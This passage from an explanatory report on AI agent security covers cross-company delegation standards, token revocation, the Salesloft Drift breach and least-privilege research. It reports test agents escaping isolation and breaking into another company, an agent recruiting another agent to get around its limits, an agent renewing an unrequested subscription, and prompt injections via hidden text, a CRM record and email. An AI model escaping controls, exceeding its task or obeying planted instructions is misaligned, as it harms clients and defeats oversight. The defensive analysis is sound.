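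Controls around the agent can also fail at companies with plenty of expertise. OpenAI released its guide the month after its own test agents escaped their isolation and broke into Hugging Face. The incident is a reason for a client to rely first on permissions it can check itself, though not an argument against enforced limits as such.

An emergency stop also requires both the provider and the client to act. OpenAI warns that stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate operations. If the provider stops the agent, a token the agent has already received may remain valid, and the client's server may carry on with a deletion it has begun. If the client revokes the token, the agent keeps whatever it has read and may continue working elsewhere. Within one company, the same team can do both, but with two companies, each needs someone on call who can act and a way to reach the other at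 night.

Agents work quickly, so organisations must respond quickly when something goes wrong. Clinton cites Ponemon Institute research that found organisations took 67 days on average to contain an insider incident, and he thinks agents require a response within minutes. Having to coordinate with another company will make it harder to respond that fast.

### Widening autonomy on evidence

OpenAI suggests that companies start an agent with a clearly defined purpose and consider expanding its capabilities as they gain evidence that the limits work. This resembles the six agencies' phased deployment, but the agencies would rely on continued evaluation of the agent, while OpenAI puts more weight on whether the limits hold.

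Limits are easier to test than an agent's judgment. The client can log in with the agent's credential, try to delete a live table and confirm that the server refuses. The client learns more about that danger from a few such tests than from hundreds of successful repairs by the agent. But the tests cover only the methods someone thought to try, and Anthropic's team had not thought of its agent asking another agent for help.

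The evidence also goes out of date. An update may let a read-only connector write data, so OpenAI recommends blocking new functions until someone has reviewed them. A new model can change an agent's behaviour even if its permissions stay the same, as happened at Anthropic. A company that runs its own agent can schedule a review before each upgrade, but a client may not learn that its provider has switched models unless the provider agrees to announce it. The client can still repeat the tests on its own database at any time.

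A good record with other clients may show that a provider isolates its agents well and responds quickly to problems, but it doesn't show whether the next client has set its permissions correctly.

OpenAI gives no figures on how often its recommended limits prevent harm. Clinton writes that Anthropic's internal agent produced more than half of the code its staff submitted for review as of July 2026. The agent works in temporary environments that hold no production keys, and a person reviews each change. This is good evidence that a company can use agents heavily inside enforced limits, but Anthropic controls the agent, its environment and the systems that receive the code. None of the three companies presents comparable results for an agent that one organisation operates for another.

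A client can deploy an agent without waiting for such results if the task, such as rebuilding one test copy, is narrow enough for the client's own systems to keep the agent within it. If the task is broader, the client's server can confirm that the agent's credential permits an action, but not that the action is part of the job the client requested.

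## The case for shared identity and delegation standards between companies

Supporters of shared standards argue that no company can establish on its own who asked for a job, which agent is doing it and what authority that agent has, because another company's systems always hold part of the information. They want a common format for passing authority between companies and a common way to withdraw it.

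Suppose a technician at the provider starts the overnight database repair and goes home at six. At eight, the provider discovers that an attacker has taken over the technician's account. It disables the account but doesn't tell the client. The agent's token still works, and the client's server will do whatever the token permits until it expires or someone at the client cancels it.

In *AI Security*, an article on the Cloud Security Alliance website, Kolhe (2026) argues that such gaps are built into the way companies check credentials today. Kolhe leads product strategy for AI agents at Okta, which sells identity products. In the article, each *trust domain* has one *identity provider*, the server that signs people in and confirms their identity to other applications. A token that crosses into another domain usually carries no proof of who delegated the access, and it rarely keeps limits such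 as "read-only". If one company cancels a credential, the others may continue to accept it.

In its comments to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, describes a gap between the detailed answers people and agents expect from identity systems, which are still maturing, and what organisations have put in place. The gap exists inside organisations too. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said the government had no unified system across its agencies for establishing an agent's identity.

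### How authority can travel between companies

The proposal with the most visible industry backing is informally called *Cross App Access*. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026) specify it in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The proposal extends OAuth, the standard MCP already relies on for permission.

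The draft relies on OAuth token exchange, which the IETF defined in RFC 8693. A program gives a server one token and receives a different one. The new token can name both the actor, who does the work, and the subject, on whose behalf the actor does it. A client's records can then show that an agent acted for a technician, whereas with a shared password they would show only the technician.

Applied to the database repair, Cross App Access would work roughly like this:

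1. The technician signs in at the provider's identity server, which issues a signed statement of who the technician is.
2. The agent sends that statement back to the same server and asks to exchange it for one addressed to the client.
3. The provider's identity server checks whether the provider's policy allows the connection. If so, it signs the new statement, called a *grant*.
4. The agent presents the grant to the client's authorization server, which issues the tokens for the client's systems. This server verifies the signature, matches the technician to an account it recognises and applies the client's own rules.
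5. If the rules allow it, the server issues a short-lived access token for the test copy and nothing else.
6. The agent sends this token with its request to the database, which accepts only tokens from the client's own server.

The client therefore keeps control of its systems. Its server can refuse a valid grant or allow less than the agent asked for. The provider also gets a record of every new connection, because each one has to pass through its identity server. In the older OAuth procedure, two applications connect directly and the identity provider has no record of it.

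Every grant must state who issued it, which person it concerns, which server should receive it and which application will use it. It must also have a unique number and an expiry time. The sample grant in the draft lasts 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes. Because each grant names the server that should receive it, a thief could not use a grant stolen from one client to enter another client's systems.

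However, the draft makes several useful details optional, including the actor and the scope. Two companies could comply with it fully and still exchange grants that name the technician and the application but not the particular agent or the operations it may perform. A client that wants those details would have to require them.

Cross App Access also removes the screen where users approve a connection. In *Old security challenges, new AI risks*, Hirsch (2025), a vice-president at Okta, counts this as an advantage because attackers have tricked people into approving malicious applications and repeated requests wear users down. Moving the decision to the identity provider should make it more consistent, but one badly written policy could then affect every employee at once.

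The main difficulty for service providers is that the client's authorization server must already accept sign-ins from the provider's identity server. In Parecki and colleagues' example, a company uses a wiki and a chat application from different suppliers, and both already rely on the company's own identity provider. The company whose data is at stake therefore controls the server that confirms users' identities. In the repair, the provider would control that server, and the client would have to trust the information it supplies about the provider's staff.

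The draft allows this arrangement wherever the trust already exists, but can't create it. A service provider with 40 clients would need to set up 40 trust relationships. A client could instead give the technician an account with its own identity provider. The client would then control the sign-in but depend on the service provider to report when the technician changed jobs.

*OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining* (Schwenkschuster, 2026) describes the more general method that Cross App Access builds on. In longer chains, the same exchange repeats each time a request enters another trust domain.

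None of this is a finished standard. The IETF's OAuth working group considered an early version of *Identity Assertion Authorization Grant* (Parecki, 2025) for adoption in August 2025, and then adopted it. Parecki and colleagues issued a fourth revision on 21 May 2026, when the draft had not yet entered the IETF's final review. That revision was due to expire on 22 November, because IETF drafts lapse after six months unless updated. The chaining draft had reached version 14 by June.

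Hirsch named ten companies that, as of September 2025, planned to support Cross App Access, including AWS, Google Cloud and Salesforce. Their support would matter because many client environments run on their services, but these plans don't show how many customers use the method today.

### Why authority should shrink as it passes along

An agent may pass part of a job to another agent, which may belong to a third company. Delegation proposals therefore need a rule to stop authority from growing along the way. If $A_k$ is the set of actions permitted at step $k$, the rule is

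$$A_{k+1} \subseteq A_k.$$

Whoever receives authority may do only what the person or agent passing it on was permitted to do. Security researchers call this *attenuation*. The repair could involve three delegations: the client authorises the technician, the technician authorises the repair agent, and the repair agent asks another company's agent to analyse the log.

| Step | Who receives the authority | What they may do | Until |
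|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Technician | Read the log, read the test copy, rebuild the test copy | 06:00 |
| 2 | Provider's repair agent | Read the log, rebuild the test copy | 02:00 |
| 3 | Another company's log-analysis agent | Read the log | 00:15 |

If someone manipulates the log-analysis agent into requesting a rebuild, the client's server should refuse, even though the technician and the repair agent could both have made that request. The repair agent also cannot give anyone access to the live orders, because it never had that access. The time limits follow the same rule, so nobody further down the chain can keep access after 06:00.

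To enforce the rule, the client's server needs a trustworthy record of the whole delegation chain. With only the last token, it can check what that token permits, but not whether the repair agent had the right to pass the permission on. NIST's identity engineers point to *transaction tokens*, a specification still in development that would carry details of the original authority through a series of calls by people and agents.

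Even when every server enforces the rule, each agent could pass on all the permissions it received, because a subset can be equal to the whole set. If the client gives the technician an administrator's account at the start, every later step could carry the same excessive access. The rule does not help the client choose the first set of permissions well.

Several narrow permissions can also add up to a dangerous one. Kolhe imagines an agent with separate tokens for three sales systems, HubSpot, Salesforce and Gong. Somebody hides an instruction in a HubSpot record, and the agent follows it by reading sales opportunities in Salesforce and sending them to an outside address. Each token could be within its limits even though the combination causes harm, and the whole sequence isn't visible from any one of the three systems.

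### Proposals for richer forms of delegation

Ibrahim and Li (2026), who work at a Huawei research centre, argue in *Overlaying Governance* that OAuth tokens are poorly suited to long delegation chains. A token's contents are fixed once a server issues it, but an agent may generate an action that nobody listed or pass work to another agent partway through a task. Nesting one token inside another can record the chain, but it adds work at every step and the contents remain fixed.

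One proposed alternative borrows from contract law, where one party delegates a duty, another performs it and a third is entitled to the result. In a repair, the provider would delegate the work to its agent, and the client would be entitled to the result. Each delegation comes with conditions, such as an expiry after ten seconds or a requirement to use secure hardware. An employee might let an email agent read their mailbox only while the agent runs inside the company's network.

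The system stores people, agents, resources and delegations as a graph. When an agent makes a request, the system searches the graph for a valid path. The request succeeds only if the organisation's existing rules permit it and the delegation is valid and covers the request. An organisation can therefore add the method without rewriting its current permissions. Removing a delegation also removes every path that relied on it.

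Ibrahim and Li support the design with formal proofs and measure how much it slows down permission checks on large artificial models. This is evidence that the approach can work within a single authorisation system. Using it between companies raises the further problem of who maintains the graph. The client could keep it accurate only if the provider reported every delegation and withdrawal.

Engineers from Cisco, Dell, Lyft, AWS and Datum have designed an architecture that more closely fits the situation of a provider and its client. Aradhyula, Evans and colleagues presented it in *Securing Cross-Enterprise AI Agents* at DEF CON 34, the 2026 hacker conference. The architecture separates the person who started an action from the agent that carried it out. It sends both identities across each company boundary, checks the delegated authority there, applies the receiving company's policy and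 records evidence of the action.

The architecture combines existing parts. Token exchange and the Cross App Access grant carry the authority, while *verifiable credentials*, a web standard for signed digital statements, can support claims about the parties. Other components apply written policies and record activity. Aradhyula and colleagues outline a first proof of concept, so the design gives some reason to think the parts fit together, but less reason to think companies can run them reliably.

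In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind define delegation as a transfer of responsibility and accountability as well as authority, with clear roles and a clear statement of intent. They would vary the controls with the task. Deleting a database, for example, needs stricter limits on authority and liability than drafting an email, because it may be impossible to undo. A task that requires a lot of background information also exposes more private data to whoever takes it on.

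The researchers identify a danger that correct permissions would not remove. Suppose agent A gives a task to B, which gives part of it to C. If every agent carries out any request that its safety rules don't forbid, a small misunderstanding can pass down the chain unquestioned. They want agents to notice when a permitted request is ambiguous and either challenge it or ask a person. For instance, a log-analysis agent might ask why it has received customer addresses. This approach depends on the model's judgment, which supporters of enforced limits are reluctant to rely on.

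### How one company can withdraw access from another

As OpenAI warned, stopping an agent doesn't cancel its tokens, because the client's servers control whether a token is accepted. Many tokens are also self-contained, which means a server checks the signature and expiry time without confirming with the issuer that the token is still valid. To cancel such a token early, the client needs an additional check, such as comparing the token in every request against a list of cancelled tokens.

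Cross App Access only partly solves this. When the provider disables the technician's account, its identity server can refuse to issue more grants. But the client's server has already issued an access token in exchange for an earlier grant, and that token remains valid. If the repair agent has called a third company, that company may have issued another token.

Short token lifetimes limit the damage from a missed cancellation. If tokens last 15 minutes, the agent keeps access for at most 15 more minutes. It can still do serious damage in that time, since deleting a table takes only one operation. Kolhe cites an Okta figure of 5,000 operations per minute for agents, which would allow 75,000 in 15 minutes, though many agents are surely slower and Okta has an interest in publishing a high number.

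*Shared security signals* are meant to close the remaining gap. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework defines messages of this kind. In the case of the hijacked technician's account, the process would be roughly as follows:

1. The provider disables the account.
2. Its identity server sends a signed message, identifying the account and the event, to the companies that have subscribed to its signals.
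3. The client's system verifies the signature and finds the sessions and tokens connected with that account.
4. The client's system cancels them, or alerts someone who can decide what to do.

The client must already have subscribed to the provider's messages, and both companies need a way to confirm that they mean the same account. The client must also act on the message, since the provider can't cancel tokens on the client's server. A third company that joined the job later may not be on the provider's list. A mistaken or forged message could also interrupt legitimate work at dozens of clients.

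Much of the problem of coordinating revocation seems to be adoption and agreement on details. Kolhe calls the lack of coordinated revocation "a missing protocol", but the same article recommends IPSIE, an OpenID Foundation project on secure identity for businesses, for exchanging risk signals.

FSI-CopilotGov's *Control 2.17*, an unofficial guide for financial firms that use Microsoft's Copilot, warns that permissions may persist after a contract with an outside company ends. It recommends that firms keep a register of these relationships and a procedure for closing each one. The firm would disable the outside agent's identity, delete exceptions to its access policies, remove connections to the other company's MCP servers, withdraw any agents it had published there and get written confirmation of what happened to the data. For the strictest level of control, the guide suggests that outside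 companies renew their security statements every quarter and that the firm automatically suspend any whose statements are out of date.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

Supporters of shared standards often point to a breach in August 2025. Hundreds of companies were using Drift, an AI chat agent from Salesloft, to find promising sales leads. Each had given Drift OAuth tokens for its account at Salesforce, which hosts customer records. Attackers compromised the Drift integration and obtained those tokens.

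Kolhe says the attackers used the tokens from 8 to 17 August to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which Kolhe quotes, dated the activity from as early as 8 August to at least 18 August. The attack exposed more than 700 companies. The attackers reached support cases, contact details and 104 API tokens (credentials used by programs) at the internet company Cloudflare, and customer analytics and information on marketing workflows at the analytics company Heap. Kolhe also lists email and calendar data in Google Workspace.

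Drift revoked its credentials on 20 August, but Cloudflare did not receive notice until 23 August. Until then, Cloudflare couldn't start working out what the attackers had taken. The delay mattered because stolen support cases can contain other credentials, as Cloudflare's did, and a company can't replace those until it knows they are at risk.

The breach strongly supports the earlier concern about a supplier that holds tokens for many customers. One compromise gave attackers access to hundreds of companies, and even a customer with excellent security could lose data. The breach is weaker evidence about how AI agents behave. The attackers used stolen credentials, which would have been just as dangerous if an ordinary program had held them, and nothing in Kolhe's account suggests that the agent's decisions played a part.

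Kolhe concludes that the companies needed coordinated revocation, but the dates only partly support this. The recorded theft ended about two days before Drift revoked its credentials, so sending the revocation to everyone instantly would not have protected the data already copied. It could have given Cloudflare three more days to replace exposed credentials. To prevent most of the theft, someone would have had to notice it earlier and share the warning.

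The description of 700 companies checking tokens independently also needs qualification. Most of the access that Kolhe describes went through Salesforce, which hosted the customers' separate accounts. Salesforce could therefore look for unusual activity across many of these accounts without a new standard.

Other measures might have done more. NIST's engineers explain that an ordinary *bearer token* works for anyone who presents it. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a token to a secret key, so a thief needs both. This would defeat many thefts, but not one in which the attacker also gains control of the supplier's keys. Shorter token lifetimes would have helped if the attackers had been unable to get new tokens.

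Cross App Access is less clearly a remedy, because the draft covers access on behalf of a signed-in user, and a service such as Drift may work around the clock with nobody signed in. Overnight repairs raise the same problem. A company can create an identity for the agent itself, as Clinton recommends for some tasks, but its records must then show which person is responsible for the agent.

### NIST's work on agent identity

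NIST is trying to show companies how to use and adapt existing identity systems for agents, and hasn't proposed a new one. In a February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked industry whether an agent's identity should be permanent or exist only for one task, and whether it should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. They also asked how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. If each repair agent receives a new identity, for example, the client can withdraw that identity without affecting other jobs, but may find it harder to notice repeated mistakes by the same provider.

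*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the programme entry for a conference talk on 10 November, says the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. The entry also describes a planned project to demonstrate how systems can identify agents, verify their credentials and authorise their actions.

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) would run the project. In November, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed it as seeking comments ("SI", for "super intelligence", is now the US government's term for AI). The centre had published a summary of the responses and opened an online resource hub, but had not yet drafted a project description. It now accepts comments with no deadline. A company could therefore wait some time for a tested official example.

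NIST has made more progress on the underlying credentials. On 15 September, it finalised guidelines to help organisations avoid exposing identity and access tokens to attackers (NIST, 2026). *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the guidelines cover how federal agencies and cloud companies should issue, verify and revoke tokens. The engineers writing about agents had already recommended the draft, since an agent's tokens need the same protection as any others.

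*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the next instalment in NIST's series on agent identity, appeared on 27 October. Such principles can guide a company's design, but two companies' servers also need a shared technical format to exchange proof of authority.

### Whether existing frameworks are enough

The most common position in comments to NIST on agent security is that it should extend existing frameworks rather than create a new regime. Wallsten and Oh Lam list Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi and several trade and research organisations among those who take this view. These commenters want NIST to add guidance on agents to its catalogues of security controls and its AI risk management framework. Companies already use these documents, so they could adopt additions faster than a separate system.

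This is a good objection to replacing everything, but few supporters of shared delegation propose that. Cross App Access extends OAuth, and the DEF CON design combines existing standards. NIST's engineers also expect established practices to be the foundation. They note that companies can already use short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens for a single recipient, and blame many current problems on companies that don't.

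Existing frameworks mostly tell an organisation which protections it needs. They don't necessarily let its server interpret another company's statement that an agent is working for a particular technician. Wallsten and Oh Lam found broad agreement that NIST's digital identity guidelines are a foundation but incomplete for agents. Twilio, Cloudflare, Ericsson and others support Okta's call for separate agent identities, and the requests include verifiable credentials, limited authority and fast revocation.

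Some critics think extending current systems will not be enough. Hushmesh, which is developing an alternative, argued in a comment below the August article by NIST's engineers that every agent depends on its operator's staff, keys and infrastructure. When agents from several companies work together, a client inherits all of those dependencies, so Hushmesh wants a new technical foundation that would let the client verify them. Another commenter objected that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access.

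The second criticism would also apply to a new identity system. An agent with a valid chain of delegation could still delete the live orders by mistake if its permissions covered them.

Commercial interests also affect the debate. Kolhe, Hirsch and Parecki work for Okta and Campbell works for Ping Identity, both of which sell identity products. McGuinness is listed as independent. Cross App Access has the identity provider approve connections between applications, which would make identity products more important. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, has proposed a domain-based naming service for agents. SpruceID, another identity company, has submitted comments to NIST on how systems should identify and authorise agents.

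The companies have relevant expertise, and their proposals can still be sound despite these interests. An open draft that competitors write together carries less risk than one supplier's private format. But Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that if NIST adopts one architecture, every other company may have to build for it and its designer could gain a lasting advantage. Even a voluntary standard could become hard to avoid once courts, insurers or government buyers treat it as the measure of reasonable care. Wallsten and Oh Lam don't see capture by a single firm as a major problem at present, because the comments came from companies at many layers of the market. A trade group for app developers was concerned that guidance designed around the largest companies' resources could exclude small ones.

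A client and a provider that work together directly can manage many of these problems before the standards are ready. The client can create a separate identity for one repair, issue a short-lived token from its own server and require the provider by contract to report a compromised account immediately. The provider must repeat these arrangements with each of its 40 clients, which is expensive but possible.

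The case for waiting is stronger when the provider's agent passes work to companies the client has never dealt with. The client may have no contract with them, no way to check what authority they received, and nobody to call to stop the work. Until it can verify and revoke the authority passed along the whole chain, the client can reasonably forbid the provider's agent to delegate further.

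## Whether an agent's access can be held to one client and one task

Enforced limits work only if a company can make an agent's permissions narrow enough to contain a mistake but broad enough for the agent to finish the job. Companies rarely manage this even with ordinary software. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a security vendor's finding that accounts on several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub, 99.8% of which had more access than they needed.

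### Why an agent's needs are hard to know in advance

Unlike a backup script, an agent often has an incomplete plan when someone grants it authority. Zhou and Zhang explain that it may discover a resource or choose a tool only after seeing earlier results. The first grant must therefore allow the agent to investigate while still restricting what it does next. An agent investigating the failed nightly job could trace the failure to a damaged table, a wrong setting, an expired password or a full disk.

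An agent can also keep its authority to act after the reason for it has ended. If an agent gets no reply after an operation, it may try again and carry out the operation twice. A second agent may continue with a subtask after the first agent has changed the plan.

Parkinson and colleagues use a coding assistant connected to GitHub to show why it is difficult to limit an agent's access to one task. With one common type of token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change something, in every repository its user can access. It needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. A token that could only read one repository would have blocked a reported attack in which hidden text led an agent to publish its user's private code. But the user might next ask the assistant to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and then ask about a different repository.

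Companies can't rely on agents to limit their own access. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Parkinson et al., 2026) describes a test of 11 models in 544 scenarios, each offering three tools with lower privileges and three with higher ones for the same request. Six of the models chose a tool with unnecessary privileges in more than 30% of the scenarios.

### Four limits on the same agent

An agent's *effective authority* is what it can actually do once every limit applies. Ideally it would be the intersection of four sets:

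$$E = R \cap P \cap C \cap T$$

Here $R$ is what the person requesting the work may do, $P$ is what the provider allows its agent to do, $C$ is what the client has granted, and $T$ is what the task needs.

Each of the four sets prevents a different problem. Without $R$, one client's employee could use the agent to fetch another client's data. Without $P$, the provider could not ban its repair agents from ever creating new user accounts, for example. Without $C$, the client would have no control over its own systems. Without $T$, an agent could take actions outside its task, as OpenAI's invoice agent did when it renewed a subscription nobody had asked it to renew. Administrators can write down $R$, $P$ and $C$ before the job starts, but $T$ becomes clear only during the work.

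Suppose each of the provider's 40 clients has six systems: a live database, a test copy, a job scheduler, a log store, backups and file storage. Suppose there are five operations: read, change, rebuild, delete and grant access to others. The client attaches the log to its request, so at first the agent needs only to read and rebuild the test copy.

| Credential | Clients | Systems | Operations | Permitted combinations |
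|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared by all clients | 40 | 6 | 5 | 1,200 |
| One for each client | 1 | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| One for this task | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Separating the clients removes 97.5% of the combinations without removing any access the agent needs, since this repair never requires another client's systems. Going from 30 to 2 is harder because it requires guessing correctly what the repair will involve, but only this step protects the orders. If someone has mistyped the address in the job's settings, an agent with either of the broader credentials could rebuild the live database by mistake. If the agent had the task credential, the live database would reject the attempt.

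The counts give every combination equal weight, although deleting live orders is far worse than reading a test table. They are also right only if the agent can't reach any other credential. Parkinson and colleagues define effective authority to include anything an agent can cause through a credential or tool server within its reach. If the provider makes 40 separate credentials but stores them all in a folder the agent can read, the agent still has 1,200 combinations.

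### When the fault lies elsewhere

Suppose the agent rebuilds the test copy and the job fails again. The real cause is in the scheduler, which runs the job under an account that can no longer write to the table. With its two permissions, the agent cannot see or correct this setting. It has to report failure, and a technician finishes the work in the morning.

A time-limited extension would avoid the delay:

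1. The agent asks to read the scheduler's settings for 15 minutes.
2. The client has already listed this as an acceptable extension for repair jobs, so its server agrees automatically. The agent now has three permissions.
3. The agent finds the wrong account and asks to change that setting.
4. The client's rules require a person to agree to changes in the scheduler. An employee on call approves the request for ten minutes, which brings the total to four.
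5. The server withdraws both extensions when the job ends or the time runs out, whichever comes first.

If the agent asked to change the live database, the server would refuse, because the client never listed that as a possible extension. The agent's authority grows as it learns more, but only within limits the client set beforehand.

Parkinson and colleagues propose a more elaborate version called *elastic least privilege*. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and may borrow more within limits set by its owner. Borrowing draws on a budget that refills over time, and more powerful permissions use more of it, for instance 1 unit for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The agent can see these amounts while it plans, so it can choose a route that uses less of the budget or return a permission it no longer needs.

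Some combinations are never available. One rule forbids an agent from having all three of the following in one session: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to change something or send information out. The price rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, by a factor of

$$s = \frac{1}{1-\phi},$$

where $\phi$ is the share of the combination that the session already includes. The factor is 1.5 after one of the three and 3 after two, and the system refuses the third. Returning a permission doesn't reset the count, because the agent still has what it read.

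This rule could prevent the nightly repair. If the log contains customers' comments and addresses, reading it exposes the agent to both untrusted input and sensitive data, and the agent is then not allowed to change anything for the rest of the session. The client would have to remove those details from the log first or have a technician make the change. Parkinson and colleagues haven't tested the scheme and say it is an open question how well it works in practice.

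### Separate credentials and temporary rights

Simpler versions of these ideas are already standard advice. Huntress' *AI Security Best Practices for MSPs* is a checklist for managed service providers, the outside firms that run other companies' IT. It recommends separating credentials by client, tenant, environment and workload, starting agents with read-only access, and adding permission to make changes only when the work requires it. It also recommends two approvals for any action that could affect several clients. Huntress sells security monitoring to these firms, but this advice mostly concerns settings they can change without buying anything.

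In July 2026, Microsoft gave similar advice to companies running their own agents. It recommends giving each agent one lasting identity with a named owner, because a new identity for every job would be hard to manage, and making the agent's permissions temporary. It warns that temporary access becomes permanent in practice unless it expires automatically. Roles should match small units of work, such as creating a draft ticket, and agents should use different roles for gathering evidence and making repairs. Every system that receives a request should check the permissions, even if another system has already done so.

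Narrow permissions can be dangerous in combination, as in Kolhe's example of the three sales systems, so Microsoft also wants companies to review an agent's permissions together. It advises companies to list their agents' identities and replace broad roles with ones limited to a task before they expand their use of agents, particularly across tenants.

The burden on a service provider is mostly administrative. A provider that uses separate credentials for six systems at each of 40 clients must issue, renew and withdraw 240 credentials. Software can do much of this, but each client must cooperate, and a small client may find it easier to hand over an administrator's password.

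How long a permission lasts matters as well as how much it covers. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts the unnecessary permissions an agent has at each step of a job. A three-step job, for example, might need permission only to read a file at the first step, to change a setting at the second and to send a message at the third.

- If the agent gets all three permissions at the start and keeps them, it has two unnecessary ones at every step, or six in total.
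- If it gets each permission when needed but never gives it back, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3.
- If each permission expires with its step, the total is zero.

Across 12 simulated workflows, the average totals were 26, 13 and 0, compared with 117 for an agent with every permission in its field. The zero is an ideal figure because the researchers told the system exactly what each step needed, and a real company doesn't have that information.

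In a separate test, Yu and colleagues had a small AI model handle simulated email, and planted an instruction to send a second message after the legitimate one. The model sent the second message in all nine runs where its permission to send was still active, and in none of the three where it had expired. The model completed the required steps every time. The test covered only one workflow and very few runs, but it shows how an expiry can stop a harmful action without identifying the instruction as malicious.

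A provider can also store the password in an intermediary program and give the agent only a temporary session token that works with that program. Noyan argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent can't misuse a credential that is absent from its context, however well it reasons or evades detection. This prevents leaks and stops the agent from taking the password elsewhere. The agent can still ask the intermediary to do something harmful, so the intermediary needs its own rules. An intermediary that held the passwords of 40 clients would also be as attractive a target as Salesloft's store of tokens was.

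### Working out permissions from a plan

A system can calculate an agent's permissions from its plan instead of guessing what the task needs. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, and IBM, built such a system in *MiniScope*. The agent submits a list of the calls it intends to make. MiniScope finds the smallest set of permissions that covers them, asks the user to approve any new ones, and then blocks calls outside that set. It also keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent.

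Finding the smallest set takes some calculation because permissions overlap. In Google Calendar, users can authorise 24 of the 37 available functions through more than one permission. MiniScope gives each permission $v$ a cost, equal to the number of functions it opens, and solves

$$\min \sum_{v} \text{cost}(v)\,x_v,$$

where $x_v$ is 1 if the system selects the permission and 0 if it doesn't. Every call in the plan must have at least one selected permission that covers it.

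Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope, their system for limiting an agent's permissions, on AI-written requests to ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. Leading AI models asked to choose the permissions directly found the smallest set that each request needed in 70–83% of cases. MiniScope added only 1–6% to the time a request took.

They also compared the permissions that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested with those their advertised functions required, and found six connectors that requested more than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 functions when 32 would have been enough. The extra permissions allowed it to change and delete emails, although the interface described it as read-only. This is some of the best evidence that companies could narrow access without losing functionality, because the advertised functions didn't require the extra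 permissions.

The evidence on usefulness is weaker. In a simulation of three months of Gmail requests, users had to confirm permissions for 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. Zhu and colleagues evaluated permissions, delay and confirmations, but not how many attacks the system stopped or how many tasks it blocked.

MiniScope also depends on the permissions that each service offers. Slack's standard permission to send messages typically covers everyone in the workspace, so MiniScope can't restrict the agent to one recipient without an extension. Some plans also have no single best set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope's designers don't discuss whether their solution is unique. If a task could use either permission to read all calendars or permission to edit one, neither is narrower than the other, and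 someone must decide which risk is worse.

MiniScope also calculates permissions from the agent's own plan. If the agent wrongly decides to delete the live database, MiniScope will correctly calculate the permission needed and prompt the user to approve it. When a provider is repairing a client's system, that request should go to someone who knows the client's systems and can recognise that deletion isn't part of the job.

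Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Microsoft, describe a system called Prudentia in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. Instead of issuing permissions, Prudentia labels data by how trustworthy it is and who may read it, and shows the agent which actions the labels allow. The agent can then look for a plan that complies with the labels from the start, so it runs into fewer refusals.

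For example, an email might list ten chores that each require a consequential action. If the agent reads the untrusted email in the ordinary way, a person must approve each action separately. With Prudentia, the agent can ask the person to endorse the email once and then do all ten chores without further approval.

Kolluri and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work. They counted the tasks that an agent finished with no approvals. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, the results were:

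| Type of agent | Tasks finished with no human approval |
|---|---|
| Basic agent that needs approval for every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Same agent with data labels and rules | 35.5% |
| FIDES, an earlier system that also hides untrusted text from the planning model | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

So even the best of these agents failed or needed a person's help on about four in ten tasks. With the o4-mini model, Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks and needed 19 approvals across them, while FIDES completed 75.7% and needed 37. These are old models, and newer ones would probably complete more tasks.

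Earlier studies reported that strict controls of this kind prevented agents from completing up to 30% of tasks on AgentDojo. Kolluri and colleagues object that those studies compared protected agents that could not ask for approval with unprotected agents that in effect had unlimited approval. The criticism is fair, and it means that a person could have allowed some of the blocked tasks. Approvals are still a real burden for a provider, because the person who has to give them may work for the client and be unavailable when the agent asks.

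### Checking every tool call

Permissions usually specify a kind of action, but whether an action is safe often depends on its details. For example, a rule may allow an agent to rebuild databases when only one of them is safe to rebuild. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of popular software for building agents, found that the software controlled which tools an agent could see but didn't by default authorise each call.

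*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) fills this gap with rules that cover both the tool and the values the agent gives it. A rule for the nightly repair might allow the rebuild tool only if the target is the test copy's exact address. Ordinary software checks each call against the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows, so the result doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

Writing such rules for every job would take too long, so a second AI model drafts them from the user's request and revises them as the agent learns more. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that the old rules permit and $A(P')$ the set that the new ones permit, Progent applies the revision automatically only when

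$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

Any other revision counts as an expansion and needs approval from a person or a fixed setting. An attacker who deceives the model that drafts the rules therefore can't widen the agent's access unnoticed.

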